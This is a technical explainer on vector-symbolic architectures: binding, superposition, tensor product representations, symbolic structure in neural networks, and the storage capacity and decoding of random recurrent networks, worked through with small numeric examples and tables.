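# Vector-symbolic architectures and symbol-like structure in neural networks

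## Binding, superposition and the question of symbols in neural networks

A vector-symbolic architecture (VSA) represents symbols, such as words or letters, as long vectors (ordered lists of numbers) and builds larger structures out of them by arithmetic. Its basic operations are binding, which joins two vectors into one that stands for the pair; superposition, which adds vectors together; and permutation, which reorders the numbers in a vector to mark position. The field, also called hyperdimensional computing, took shape in the late 1980s and the 1990s, between the symbolic tradition in artificial intelligence, which manipulates discrete tokens by explicit rules, and the connectionist tradition, which computes with networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons.

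People design VSAs by hand, whereas a neural network develops its internal code through training, which adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The network carries information in a hidden state, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning alone. Yet such networks now do well at language, mathematics and programming, where the arrangement of the parts matters as much as the parts. One candidate explanation is that training leads them to something close to a VSA. Testing that idea requires being fairly precise about what a VSA is and what would count as finding one.

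### The binding problem

Much research on the insides of neural networks assumes that each concept has its own vector and that a hidden state is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. This is one version of the linear representation hypothesis. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use the sentence "cats chase dogs" to show a problem with this assumption. The sentence's state would be the sum of the vectors for cats, chase and dogs. Addition ignores order, so "dogs chase cats" would get the same state. The same problem arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and with "if P then Q" and "if Q then P".

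Adding vectors loses grouping as well as order. A scene with a red triangle and a blue square yields the sum red + triangle + blue + square, and so does a scene with a blue triangle and a red square. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, call this failure by an older name, the "superposition catastrophe". Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the general question of how a network can record which pieces of information belong together.

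One way to restore word order is to give every combination of word and position its own vector, with unrelated vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. With 10,000 words and 20 grammatical positions, this requires 200,000 separate vectors, and McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to learn such a large vocabulary of concepts. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, add that this approach doesn't capture how the concepts are related, since cats-as-subject has no more in common with cats-as-object than with anything else. Binding avoids both problems. It starts with 10,000 vectors for the words, called fillers, and 20 for the positions, called roles, and computes a vector for any pair by a fixed rule.

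### The operations, on vectors of length eight

The simplest binding rule to follow by hand multiplies bipolar vectors, in which each component is +1 or −1, component by component. This elementwise product is written ⊙. The table stores who is chasing whom and omits the verb so that there are only two pairs to track.

| Vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
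| subject (role) | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| object (role) | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| cats (filler) | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| dogs (filler) | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| subject ⊙ cats | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| object ⊙ dogs | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| state: sum of the two pairs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
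| subject ⊙ state | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The state now depends on who does what. Swapping the animals gives (2, −2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 0, 0), which differs from the original in its second component.

To ask who the subject is, multiply the state by the subject vector again. This is unbinding. It works because every component of subject ⊙ subject is +1, so the role cancels out of its own pair:

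subject ⊙ state = cats + (subject ⊙ object ⊙ dogs).

The first term is the answer. The second, which equals (+1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1), is left over from the other pair. This is called crosstalk, the noise that other stored items add when one item is read out of a superposition. If the state had held only the cats pair, unbinding would have returned cats exactly.

The last row of the table therefore only roughly resembles the vector for cats, and a further step, clean-up, is needed to get a definite answer. Clean-up compares the noisy readout with every vector in the codebook, which lists one known vector for each symbol, and returns the most similar. Similarity can be measured with the dot product, which multiplies corresponding components and adds the results. The readout scores 6 against cats and 2 against dogs. If the codebook also contains chase, as (−1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1,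 −1), the readout scores −2 against it, so clean-up returns cats. Unbinding with the object vector instead gives a readout that scores 6 against dogs and 2 against cats, so clean-up correctly returns dogs.

However, the margin is thin. A noiseless readout would have scored 8 against cats, but crosstalk reduced the score to 6. Any word added to the vocabulary would tie with cats if its vector had +1 in positions 1, 2 and 6, as one in eight random bipolar vectors does. Working VSAs therefore use vectors with hundreds or thousands of components. In a space of N dimensions, only N directions can be exactly perpendicular, but Kleyko and colleagues explain that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with N. The cosine between two random bipolar vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√N, which is about 0.35 at length 8 and 0.01 at length 10,000. A designer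 can thus draw vectors at random for a very large vocabulary and rely on them being almost unrelated. The capacity theory of random recurrent networks covers how large the crosstalk becomes as items accumulate.

The elementwise product cannot represent a role nested inside the same role, such as the subject of a clause that is itself a subject. Multiplying by the same role vector twice cancels it, so subject ⊙ (subject ⊙ cats) equals cats. The product also gives the same result in either order. Permutation, a fixed reordering of the components such as shifting each one place along, avoids both problems. If ρ is this shift, the list Q, M, Z can be encoded as Q + ρ(M) + ρ(ρ(Z)). Shifting back twice returns Z to its original form and turns the other two letters into crosstalk.

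### Four ways to bind

Most of the schemes descend from the tensor product representation (TPR), which Paul Smolensky introduced in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) and developed at length in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). A TPR binds a filler f to a role r by taking their outer product f ⊗ r, a matrix containing the product of each component of f with each component of r. The sum of these matrices represents the whole structure.

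Unbinding can then be exact. If the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then for each role j there is an unbinding vector u_j whose dot product with r_j is 1 and with every other role 0. Multiplying the matrix by it gives

(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) u_j = Σ f_i (r_i · u_j) = f_j,

and every other filler drops out. The subject and object vectors in the table happen to be perpendicular, so the 8-by-8 matrix cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object would give back either animal with no crosstalk at all. With more roles than the role vectors have dimensions, independence is impossible and noise returns. The 1987 paper's phrase for what follows as structures grow is that the representation "saturates gracefully".

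With the outer product, binding two vectors of length 1,000 produces a million numbers, and binding in a third produces a billion. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call the outer product "a cheat" because the result is not in the same space as the original vectors. Ross Gayler's *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* (2003), which gave the field its name, calls tensor products "thoroughly impractical" for deep structures. The later schemes all compress the bound pair to the length of a single vector.

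Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the early 1990s, use real-valued random vectors and bind them by circular convolution. Component j of the result is the sum of all products a_k b_l for which k + l = j, with indices wrapping around from the last component to the first. Plate's unbinding operation, circular correlation, is approximate even when the state holds only one pair. Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes, from the mid-1990s, use vectors of zeros and ones. They bind by exclusive-or, which yields 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, and superpose by setting each bit to the majority value at that position. The worked example uses Gayler's multiply-add-permute scheme, from 1998.

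| Scheme | Symbol vectors | Binding | Unbinding one pair | Size of a bound pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product representation | real numbers | outer product | exact if roles are independent | N² |
| Holographic reduced representation | real numbers | circular convolution | approximate | N |
| Binary spatter code | 0 and 1 | exclusive-or | exact | N |
| Multiply-add-permute | +1 and −1 | elementwise product | exact | N |

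### Why the schemes form one family

Each of the compressed schemes can be read as a tensor product with most of the detail discarded. The elementwise product of two vectors is the diagonal of their outer product, which is 8 of the 64 entries in the example. Circular convolution uses all the entries and sums them along the matrix's wrap-around diagonals, as *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel and colleagues, 2020) describes. Exclusive-or becomes ordinary multiplication once 0 is rewritten as +1 and 1 as −1, so a binary spatter code binds in the same way as multiply-add-permute. Permutation can also be read this way. If each position has a role vector with a single 1 in it, so that the outer product puts each filler in its own column, then permutation amounts to shifting each column by the right amount and adding the columns.

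Picking out entries and adding them are linear operations. One can therefore write the state in every case as

state = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

where W is a fixed matrix applied to the entries of the tensor product laid out in a row, and b is a constant vector (zero in these examples). McCoy and colleagues call this a linearly-transformed TPR and report that all the major VSAs are special cases of it. The underlying reason is general. Each of these binding rules is linear in the filler when the role stays fixed, and linear in the role when the filler stays fixed. Any rule of that kind is some linear map applied to the outer product.

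*Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2020) starts from sparse vectors, which are mostly zeros, and multiplies them by a codebook to make them dense. The elementwise product of two dense vectors then equals a fixed matrix times the tensor product of the sparse originals. If the originals are sparse enough for the length of the dense vectors, techniques from compressed sensing can recover the whole tensor product from this shorter vector.

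The one exception to the equivalence is the majority vote that a binary spatter code applies to its sum. The equivalence covers binding and adding, but the vote is a threshold, which no linear map can reproduce.

The matrix W matters more than the choice of binding rule to anyone looking at a hidden state. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of letters, coded A = 1, B = 2, C = 3, so that CA is (3, 1), which is easy to read. If a transformation then sends (x, y) to, say, (2x − y, x + y), CA becomes (5, 4) and AC becomes (−1, 4), and neither number in either pair stands for a letter any more. But the structure is still there, since changing the first letter from B to C adds (2, 1) to the state whatever the second letter is. A real network's state, which has thousands of dimensions instead of two, may look like noise for the same reason.

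That regularity also makes the hypothesis falsifiable. If the effect of changing the subject depended on which object was present, a representation with plain subject and object roles would not fit, whatever the choice of vectors and W. But a good fit does not identify the binding scheme. As McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, a network that used circular convolution and one that used elementwise products would both pass the test. Their claim is about what this family of schemes shares, which is multiplicative binding followed by addition.

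### What would count as a symbol

The demand for symbols in neural networks goes back to "Connectionism and cognitive architecture", a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They argued that thought is productive (a few elements yield indefinitely many structures) and systematic (a mind that can think one arrangement of some elements can also think the others), and that the connectionist models of the day did not account for either property. Kleyko and colleagues find the paper's definitions vague and prefer Plate's later restatement, which asks whether a system can compose elements into structures and take them apart again, whether it can represent new structures made of familiar elements, and whether its processes respond to structure, and how far they do so regardless of which elements fill it.

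VSAs meet these demands by construction. In *Hey Pentti, We Did It!*, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025) specified a version of the programming language Lisp in which every expression is a vector. Their pairing operation binds one item to a "left" vector and the other to a "right" vector, then adds the results together with a marker. Unbinding and clean-up recover either item. Since Lisp can express any computation, a system that represents everything as vectors can still process symbols, within the limits of finite precision. But a network trained on examples is given no codebook and no instruction to bind anything, so researchers have to study its states and behaviour to find out whether it computes in a symbol-like way.

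Three findings would support the claim that a network has symbol-like structure. First, the parts should be reusable, so that the same vector for cats enters the state whether cats are the subject or the object. Second, the parts should combine systematically, so that a rule fitted to some role-filler pairs correctly predicts the state for a pair left out of the fitting. A network that stored cats-as-subject as an unanalysed unit would fail this test. Third, the network's behaviour should depend on both the parts and their arrangement. If an experimenter subtracts cats-as-subject from the state and adds wolves-as-subject, the network should continue as though the sentence had been about wolves. Likewise, if the experimenter moves a word to a new role, the network should continue as though the word had appeared in that role.

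What such findings would say about symbols in general is a longer-running dispute, in which McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions.

Eliminativism holds that the success of neural networks lets theorists drop symbols from their account of cognition. On this view, a symbolic description may be a useful summary, but the real explanation lies in units, weights and activations. Its standard representatives are David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland, for their 1986 work.

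Fodor and Pylyshyn defend implementationalism, the view that a network can behave like a symbol system only if it implements one internally, as a computer chip implements a program. On this view, the network is the hardware, and the theory of cognition belongs at the level of the symbols.

Limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988, falls between them. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realise them only approximately, so symbols are necessary to explain networks but not sufficient. McCoy and colleagues favour this view based on their experiments with language models. They leave open which limit is meant, but their candidates include more training, larger networks and higher numerical precision.

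These positions are harder to tell apart by experiment than their definitions suggest. A symbolic description that predicted a network's every output, including its errors, would support the implementationalist, and one that failed completely would support the eliminativist. Most real descriptions will probably work nearly all the time. A limitivist expects this, but an eliminativist can call such a description a useful summary that breaks down in the details, and an implementationalist can say that the experimenter guessed the roles slightly wrong. The pattern of the failures would therefore be better evidence than their number.

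### Description, use and capacity

"Does this network use a vector-symbolic code?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question is whether the state can be described this way. An experimenter chooses a set of roles, fits vectors and a matrix W, and checks how closely the formula reproduces the real states. A close match shows that the formula captures what is in the state, but not that the state contains everything in the formula. McCoy and colleagues point out that roles counting position from both ends of a list will fit a network that counts only from the left, because the fit can ignore the count from the right.

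Another question is whether the network uses the structure. A state may contain information that doesn't affect what the network does, so a good description of the state is not enough. Researchers have to intervene, by replacing the state with its approximation or editing a single role-filler pair, and check whether the output is what the description predicts.

The vectors of length eight were already near their limit with two pairs and three words. A recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries the past forward in a state of fixed size, has the same problem on a larger scale, because every new item adds crosstalk to all the others. A good description of the state or a successful edit to it doesn't show how many items the state can hold, but one can calculate this limit for a network whose weights are random and fixed.

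## How many items a random recurrent network can store

A recurrent network can remember its input without any training. In reservoir computing, the designer sets a network's internal weights at random, leaves them fixed, and looks for a readout that recovers past inputs from the current state. In *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) showed that many such networks carry out the operations of a VSA, and calculated how often the readout fails as the state holds more items. They could calculate this because the experimenter knows the network's weights and codebook, which makes the random network a useful reference point for trained ones.

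### The state as a sum of shifted items

The network has N neurons and reads a list of M symbols, one at a time, from an alphabet of D possible symbols. Each symbol has a random code vector of length N, which the input weights add to the state whenever that symbol arrives. The recurrent weights form an orthogonal matrix R, which changes the direction of a vector but not its length. The simplest example is a permutation. With linear neurons and no noise, the update is

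x(m) = R x(m − 1) + c(m),

where x(m) is the state after m symbols and c(m) is the code vector of the m-th symbol. The state starts at zero.

Suppose the network reads the letters F, O, X. After the first step the state is just F. The second step applies R to that and adds the new letter, giving RF + O. The third gives

x = R²F + RO + X.

Each step shifts everything already in the state and adds the new symbol unshifted, so the number of shifts applied to a symbol equals the number of steps since it arrived. After M symbols, the state is the sum of R^(M−m) c(m) over all m. This is the permutation code for lists described earlier, except that positions are counted back from the end. The symbols are fillers and the positions are roles, so the state is a linearly transformed TPR by construction.

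To find out which letter came K steps before the last one, apply the inverse of R to the state K times. For a permutation, this simply moves the components back. One step back from the end of the list gives

R⁻¹x = RF + O + R⁻¹X.

The letter O is now in its original form, while the other two letters are still scrambled. Clean-up then identifies O, using each symbol's dot product divided by N as its score.

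### Why only N and M matter

The size of the crosstalk is easiest to see with code vectors of +1s and −1s. The score for O is

(O · O)/N + (O · RF)/N + (O · R⁻¹X)/N.

The first term is exactly 1. Each of the others is an average of N products that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has mean 0 and variance 1/N. In a list of M items, the correct symbol's score therefore has mean 1 and variance (M − 1)/N. A wrong symbol has no matching term and picks up noise from all M items, so its score has mean 0 and variance M/N. For all but the shortest lists, the two variances are practically the same, and the standard deviation of the noise is √(M/N). Dividing the signal by it gives the sensitivity of the readout:

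s = √(N/M).

With 1,000 neurons and 40 items, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correct symbol's score is 5 standard deviations above the average score of a wrong one. Each score is a sum of N independent contributions, one from each neuron, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian when N is large. The mean and variance are then enough to calculate the error rate.

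The choice of code vectors has little effect on the signal-to-noise ratio. If the components have mean zero and variance V, the matching term sums to NV and the noise has a standard deviation of V√(NM), so V cancels from the ratio. The shape of the distribution adds only a small correction. Gaussian code vectors, for example, vary slightly in length, which raises the variance of the correct symbol's score from (M − 1)/N to (M + 1)/N.

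Frady and colleagues state this result for any distribution of components, but their variance formula requires the components to have a mean of zero. If the components are 0 and 1, the products no longer cancel on average, and the noise variance gains a term that grows with M². Subtracting the mean from the code vectors removes that term.

Because R preserves length, the first item in the list is exactly as readable as the last. In networks whose weights or neurons shrink old items, earlier items are less readable than later ones, including when the stream of inputs is endless.

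### Where the independence assumptions fail

The derivation treats every crosstalk term as a fresh random number. That requires four conditions:

- Every component of every code vector comes from the same distribution.
- The components are independent of one another, both within a vector and between vectors.
- R leaves the mean and variance of each component unchanged.
- Each component of a repeatedly shifted vector is independent of the corresponding component of the original, for up to about N shifts.

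Large random codebooks and random orthogonal matrices meet these conditions with high probability, but small ones may not. In the eight-component codebook used earlier to store "cats chase dogs", shifting every component of cats by one place gives the vector for chase. An eight-neuron network with that codebook and shift couldn't distinguish "cats, one step ago" from "chase, just now".

Even in a large network, the last condition eventually fails because the shifts repeat. A cyclic shift of N components returns every vector to its original form after N steps, and a random permutation has an expected cycle time of about 0.62N. This doesn't matter for lists much shorter than N, but it does for long streams in which most steps are empty.

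If only a fraction p of the steps carry a symbol, the empty steps add no crosstalk, and the sensitivity rises to √(N/(Mp)). The readout then needs a threshold for deciding whether a step was empty, and raising it produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The formula implies that a network can store a stream far longer than N if p is small enough, but Frady and colleagues acknowledge that this is too optimistic, because items far enough apart in time end up with the same number of effective shifts. In work based on compressed sensing, which recovers the whole history at once, the number of neurons must also grow with a power of log M.

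### From sensitivity to error rate

The readout is correct when the right symbol outscores all D − 1 rivals. Measure the scores in units of the noise, so that the right symbol scores s + h, where h is a standard Gaussian variable. One rival falls below this with probability G(s + h), where G is the cumulative Gaussian distribution, and all of them do so with probability G(s + h)^(D−1). Averaging over h gives the accuracy:

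p = ∫ (1/√(2π)) e^(−h²/2) G(s + h)^(D−1) dh.

When s is zero, this equals 1/D, which is chance. With two symbols, it reduces to G(s/√2). In general it has no closed form, but a computer can evaluate it to any precision.

For low error rates there is a useful approximation. First treat the D − 1 comparisons as independent, which gives G(s/√2)^(D−1). They aren't really independent, because all of them involve the same score for the right symbol, but this matters less when errors are rare. Next, replace the tail of the Gaussian with an exponential bound, so that each rival wins with probability ½e^(−s²/4). The chance that any rival wins is then roughly e = ½(D − 1)e^(−s²/4), where e on the left is the error rate. Solving for s gives

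s² = 4[ln(D − 1) − ln(2e)],

and since s² = N/M, the number of items a network can hold is M = N/s².

With 1,000 neurons, an alphabet of 27 symbols (the English letters and a space), and an error rate of 1 percent, ln 26 is 3.26 and −ln 0.02 is 3.91, so s² is 28.7 and the network can store about 34 items. With 10,000 symbols, s² is 52.5 and the limit falls to 19. Frady and colleagues also derive a tighter formula from a better approximation to the Gaussian tail. The table compares both formulas with the integral.

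| Items at 1 percent error, N = 1,000 | Simple formula | Tighter formula | Full integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 27 | 34 | 44 | about 46 |
| D = 10,000 | 19 | 22 | about 25 |

The simple formula thus underestimates capacity by about a quarter, but it shows what determines the limit. The number of items grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so 4,000 neurons would hold 76 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The size of the alphabet and the error rate affect capacity only logarithmically. Making the alphabet 370 times larger reduces the number of items by less than half, and cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent reduces the 34 items to 26.

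At an error rate of 1 percent per item, the network recovers all 34 letters correctly only about 71 percent of the time, if the errors are independent.

### Capacity in bits

Counting items makes a network with a small alphabet look better than one with a large alphabet, although each of its items carries less information. Frady and colleagues therefore also measure capacity in bits per neuron. If the readout is correct with probability p and its mistakes fall evenly on the other symbols, one item yields

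p log₂(pD) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)D/(D − 1))

bits. Multiplying by M and dividing by N gives the information per neuron.

For D = 27, the information stored per neuron peaks at nearly 0.4 bits, when the readout gets about a third of the letters wrong. The figures below, for 1,000 neurons, come from evaluating the integral.

| Letters stored | Share misread | Bits per letter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
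| 46 | 1 percent | 4.63 | 213 |
| 167 | 34 percent | 2.25 | 376 |
| 500 | 69 percent | 0.61 | 305 |

Going from 46 letters to 167 roughly halves the information the readout gives about each letter, but there are 3.6 times as many letters, so the total rises. Beyond 167, the information per letter falls faster than the number of letters grows, so the total falls. A readout that is right two-thirds of the time among 27 options is still strong evidence, but turning that evidence into reliable data would require redundancy in the stored list, as in an error-correcting code. A list of 46 letters is better for looking up a single letter, such as the fifth, so peak capacity is the wrong measure for that purpose.

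Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from the choice of operating point. Tony Plate showed in the early 1990s that capacity grows in proportion to N, and put it at no less than 0.16 bits per neuron. He used the probability of decoding every stored item correctly with a fixed threshold. Under that criterion, a readout is wrong if a rival symbol also crosses the threshold, even when the right symbol scores higher. For D = 27, the tighter high-fidelity formula gives 0.27 bits per neuron, and the full integral gives nearly 0.4. For large alphabets, the integral gives a little over 0.5.

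A network that stores only one item can do better. N neurons have 2^N possible vectors of +1s and −1s, so if each vector stands for a different symbol, it carries N bits, or 1 bit per neuron. If the codebook is random instead, some symbols will share a vector by chance. This lowers the accuracy to about 63 percent when D = 2^N, but the information per neuron still approaches 1 bit as N grows.

Adding a second item roughly halves the capacity. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017), an earlier version of this work, describes superposition as lossy compression. The sum of two bipolar vectors has components of −2, 0 or 2, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives 1.5 bits of entropy per neuron. This readout recovers only about 0.5 bits of that as information about the two symbols.

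### The same limit for different codes

Frady and colleagues checked the theory by simulating the recall of random lists. Their schemes differ in how they draw the code vectors and in how they mark position:

| Scheme | Code vectors | How each step marks position |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperdimensional computing | random +1s and −1s | permutation |
| Holographic reduced representation | Gaussian | circular convolution with a fixed key |
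| Fourier holographic reduced representation | complex numbers of length 1 with random phases | elementwise product or circular convolution with a fixed key |
| Matrix binding of additive terms | Gaussian | random orthogonal matrix |

All of these ways of marking position amount to multiplying the state by a fixed matrix, so one recurrent network can implement them. Measured accuracy followed the same theoretical curve in every case. For the bipolar code, the match held across different values of N, M and D. Kleyko and colleagues also found in their survey that the theory predicts measured accuracy very closely.

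If an unknown network's recall declined along this curve, the result would be consistent with random-like codes in superposition. It wouldn't show which binding scheme the network uses, and neither would a good fit to a TPR.

Making the code vectors sparse does not change how many items this readout can recover either. Many neuroscientists and some VSA designers favour sparse codes, partly because they expect fewer collisions between items. If only a fraction q of the components are non-zero, different items overlap less, but the signal also falls because fewer neurons contribute to each matching term. The signal and the standard deviation of the noise are both multiplied by q, so s remains √(N/M). In the simulations, accuracy stayed the same until the codes were so sparse that some symbols had no non-zero components left. Sparse codes may still save energy or memory.

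The theory also covers structures other than lists. Frady and colleagues stored letter-trigram statistics from *Alice in Wonderland*, coding "abc" as ρ(ρ(a)) ⊙ ρ(b) ⊙ c, where ρ is a permutation. The errors again matched the prediction. Each vector in the sum counts as one item, so a sentence stored as three role-filler pairs counts as three items, however complicated the binding that produced each pair.

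All of this assumes that the role to unbind is known. Factoring a product when none of its factors is known is a search problem with a different scaling law. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026), which used code vectors generated by optical hardware, found that the largest search space a factorisation procedure could reliably resolve for products of three vectors grew as 10.9 N^1.56. At N = 1,000, that would be about 520,000 combinations, or about 80 options for each factor.

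### Average lists and worst cases

The integral gives an average over random codebooks and lists, and its Gaussian approximation becomes exact only as N goes to infinity. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, derived bounds that hold for any finite number of components. They start with a set of M symbols added together without shifts and count a symbol as present if its score exceeds one half.

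If a single codebook has to work for every possible set of M symbols, it has to work even when someone inspects it and chooses M symbols whose vectors all lean slightly towards the vector of some absent symbol. Their crosstalk would add up instead of partly cancelling, so it would grow in proportion to M instead of √M. Guarding against this takes a number of components proportional to M² ln D. If the codebook only has to work, with high probability, for one set chosen in advance, a number proportional to M ln D is enough, which is the same scaling that Frady and colleagues found.

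For N = 1,000 and D = 27, with the chance of failure kept below 1 percent, the bound for every set guarantees only 3 items and the bound for a single set guarantees 14. The simple formula from the average-case theory gives 24 items for a comparable requirement, that a whole list be recovered correctly 99 percent of the time. The 14 is lower than the 24 mainly because a guarantee has to be cautious. The 3 is lower still because covering every set is a harder task than covering a single one.

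The worst case matters in practice because trained networks often give related words similar vectors, so the crosstalk from a list of related words would point in a common direction. The average-case figure is therefore best read as what a network could hold if its codes were as good as random ones.

Repeated symbols also weaken the guarantees. The crosstalk in a list such as A, A, A comes from comparing one vector with shifted copies of itself, and these comparisons are not fully independent. Thomas and colleagues can still bound this crosstalk for cyclic shifts, but their bound requires about twice as many vector components.

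Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang reach similar conclusions by a different method in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2023). They write a set as a list of D zeros and ones, with a one for each symbol present, and treat the VSA's state as a random projection of that list into N dimensions. Such projections nearly preserve lengths and dot products, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Counting exactly how many symbols two sets share requires N to grow with the product of their sizes, up to a logarithmic factor. Checking whether a set of M symbols contains a given symbol therefore takes on the order of M components, while comparing two sets of M symbols takes on the order of M².

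For lists encoded by cyclic shifts, Clarkson and colleagues bound the number of components needed to estimate the length of the state vector to within a given percentage. Their bound grows with the square of the number of times the most frequent symbol appears. Frady and colleagues' formula has no such term, because they treat every shifted copy as a new random vector. The difference should matter little for random lists over a large alphabet, but it could matter for text, where a few words make up much of a passage.

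### Readouts that remove crosstalk

The limit of about half a bit per neuron depends on the readout as well as on the network's state. When the readout decodes one item in isolation, crosstalk from the other items acts like noise. But those items completely determine the crosstalk, so a readout that works out what they are can subtract it.

Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, compared ten readouts on the permutation code, with 500 components and alphabets of 5, 15 and 100 symbols. The simple dot-product readout matched the 2018 theory. A method called "explaining away" starts with that readout's guesses for the whole list. For each position, it then subtracts the vectors of all the other guessed symbols from the state, reads the position again, and repeats. This works well when most of the initial guesses are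 right, but when many are wrong, the subtraction adds noise and accuracy falls sharply. Another version subtracts only the most certain guess, the one with the largest lead over its runner-up, before reading the rest again.

Other methods treat the problem as a regression. There are MD combinations of symbol and position, of which only M are present, so one can look for a sparse set of weights on these combinations that reproduces the state. Combining such a regression with the step-by-step subtraction gave the best results:

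| Alphabet size | Previous best, bits per component | Best in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.26 |

These rates can exceed 1 because each component of a sum is an integer with many possible values, not a single bit. For an alphabet of 100 symbols, the best rate gives 630 bits for the whole state, which equals the information in 95 symbols read without error. By the simple formula, the dot-product readout can recover only 14 symbols at 1 percent error.

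The best decoding methods need several orders of magnitude more operations, and they have to decode the whole list even if the user wants only one item. They also need the full codebook and the exact rule for combining vectors. Still, they matter for interpreting a hidden state, because an item that a simple linear readout fails to find may still be there, obscured by crosstalk that a better decoder could remove.

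### Precision and rounding

The theory so far places no limit on the size of each component of the state. Hardware designers prefer components that fit in a few bits, and Angioli, Kymn and colleagues (2025) measured how much this restriction reduces performance in *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations*. They used the same list task with 500 components and up to 400 symbols. In the code they advocate, each component is one of 4, 8 or 16 evenly spaced points on a circle. Superposition adds these points as complex numbers and then rounds each sum to the nearest permitted angle.

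This code decoded more accurately than binary spatter codes, by 25.5 percent on average. It also beat unrounded integer sums of bipolar vectors, by 7.6 percent, despite using at most 4 bits per component instead of 32. This is compatible with the finding that all codes have the same capacity, because Frady and colleagues count a complex component as two neurons, one for the real part and one for the imaginary part, while Angioli and colleagues count it as one. A sum of 500 complex components contains 1,000 real numbers, so the formula predicts higher accuracy. The new result is that much of this advantage remains after rounding to a few bits. The rounded circular code also stored more information per bit of storage than any other scheme Angioli and colleagues tested.

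Angioli and colleagues rounded only once, after adding all the items, and the timing is crucial. Clarkson and colleagues analysed bipolar vectors whose sum is rounded back to +1 or −1 in each component. If the sum is rounded only once, at the end, each component of the state agrees with the corresponding component of any stored item slightly more than half the time. The excess over one half shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, and the number of components needed to test for one item still grows only as M log D.

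If the system instead rounds after every addition, a component agrees with the first of M items with probability ½ + 1/2^M. After ten items, that is 50.1 percent, barely above chance, while agreement with the most recent item is 75 percent. Rounding only once, at the end, gives about 62 percent for all ten items.

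## The random network on an endless stream of inputs

The capacity formula for a list assumes that the state is empty when the list begins. But a network that monitors a sensor or reads text without a break is never reset. If its recurrent weights preserve length, every item it has ever received stays in the state at full strength, and the sensitivity √(N/M) falls towards zero as the number of items M grows. With 10,000 neurons and an alphabet of 27 symbols, such a network can hold about 349 letters at 1 percent error. After a million letters, the sensitivity is 0.1 and the readout is close to guessing for every item, including the newest. Older items therefore have to fade from the state if the network is to keep working.

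### Shrinking the state at every step

The simplest way to forget is to multiply the recurrent weights by a factor L slightly below 1:

x(m) = L R x(m − 1) + c(m).

An item that arrived K steps ago now has strength L^K. Its crosstalk shrinks as well. An item j steps old adds noise of variance L^(2j)/N to any readout, and these variances sum to 1/(N(1 − L²)) however long the stream runs. Dividing the signal by the standard deviation of the noise gives the formula that Frady and colleagues derived for the item K steps back:

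s(K) = L^K √(N(1 − L²)).

With N = 10,000 and L = 0.99, the newest item has a sensitivity of 14.1. The simple formula for low error rates gives about 5.36 as the sensitivity needed to read one of 27 symbols with at most 1 percent error. Sensitivity falls to that level for items about 96 steps back. The full accuracy integral gives a less conservative limit of about 110 steps.

The table covers other values of L. The forgetting time, τ = −1/ln L, is the number of steps it takes an item's strength to fall to 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its initial value.

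| L | Forgetting time (steps) | Sensitivity, newest item | Furthest item at 1 percent error | Sensitivity, 500 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 43.6 | 19 steps back | 0 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 14.1 | 96 steps back | 0.09 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 8.9 | 127 steps back | 1.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4.5 | none | 2.7 |

At L = 0.9, recent items are far clearer than they need to be, but they are lost within about 20 steps. At L = 0.999, so many old items remain that the network misreads even the newest letter about 1.4 percent of the time. But it correctly reads a letter from 500 steps back about three times in four, while the network with L = 0.99 is close to chance at that distance.

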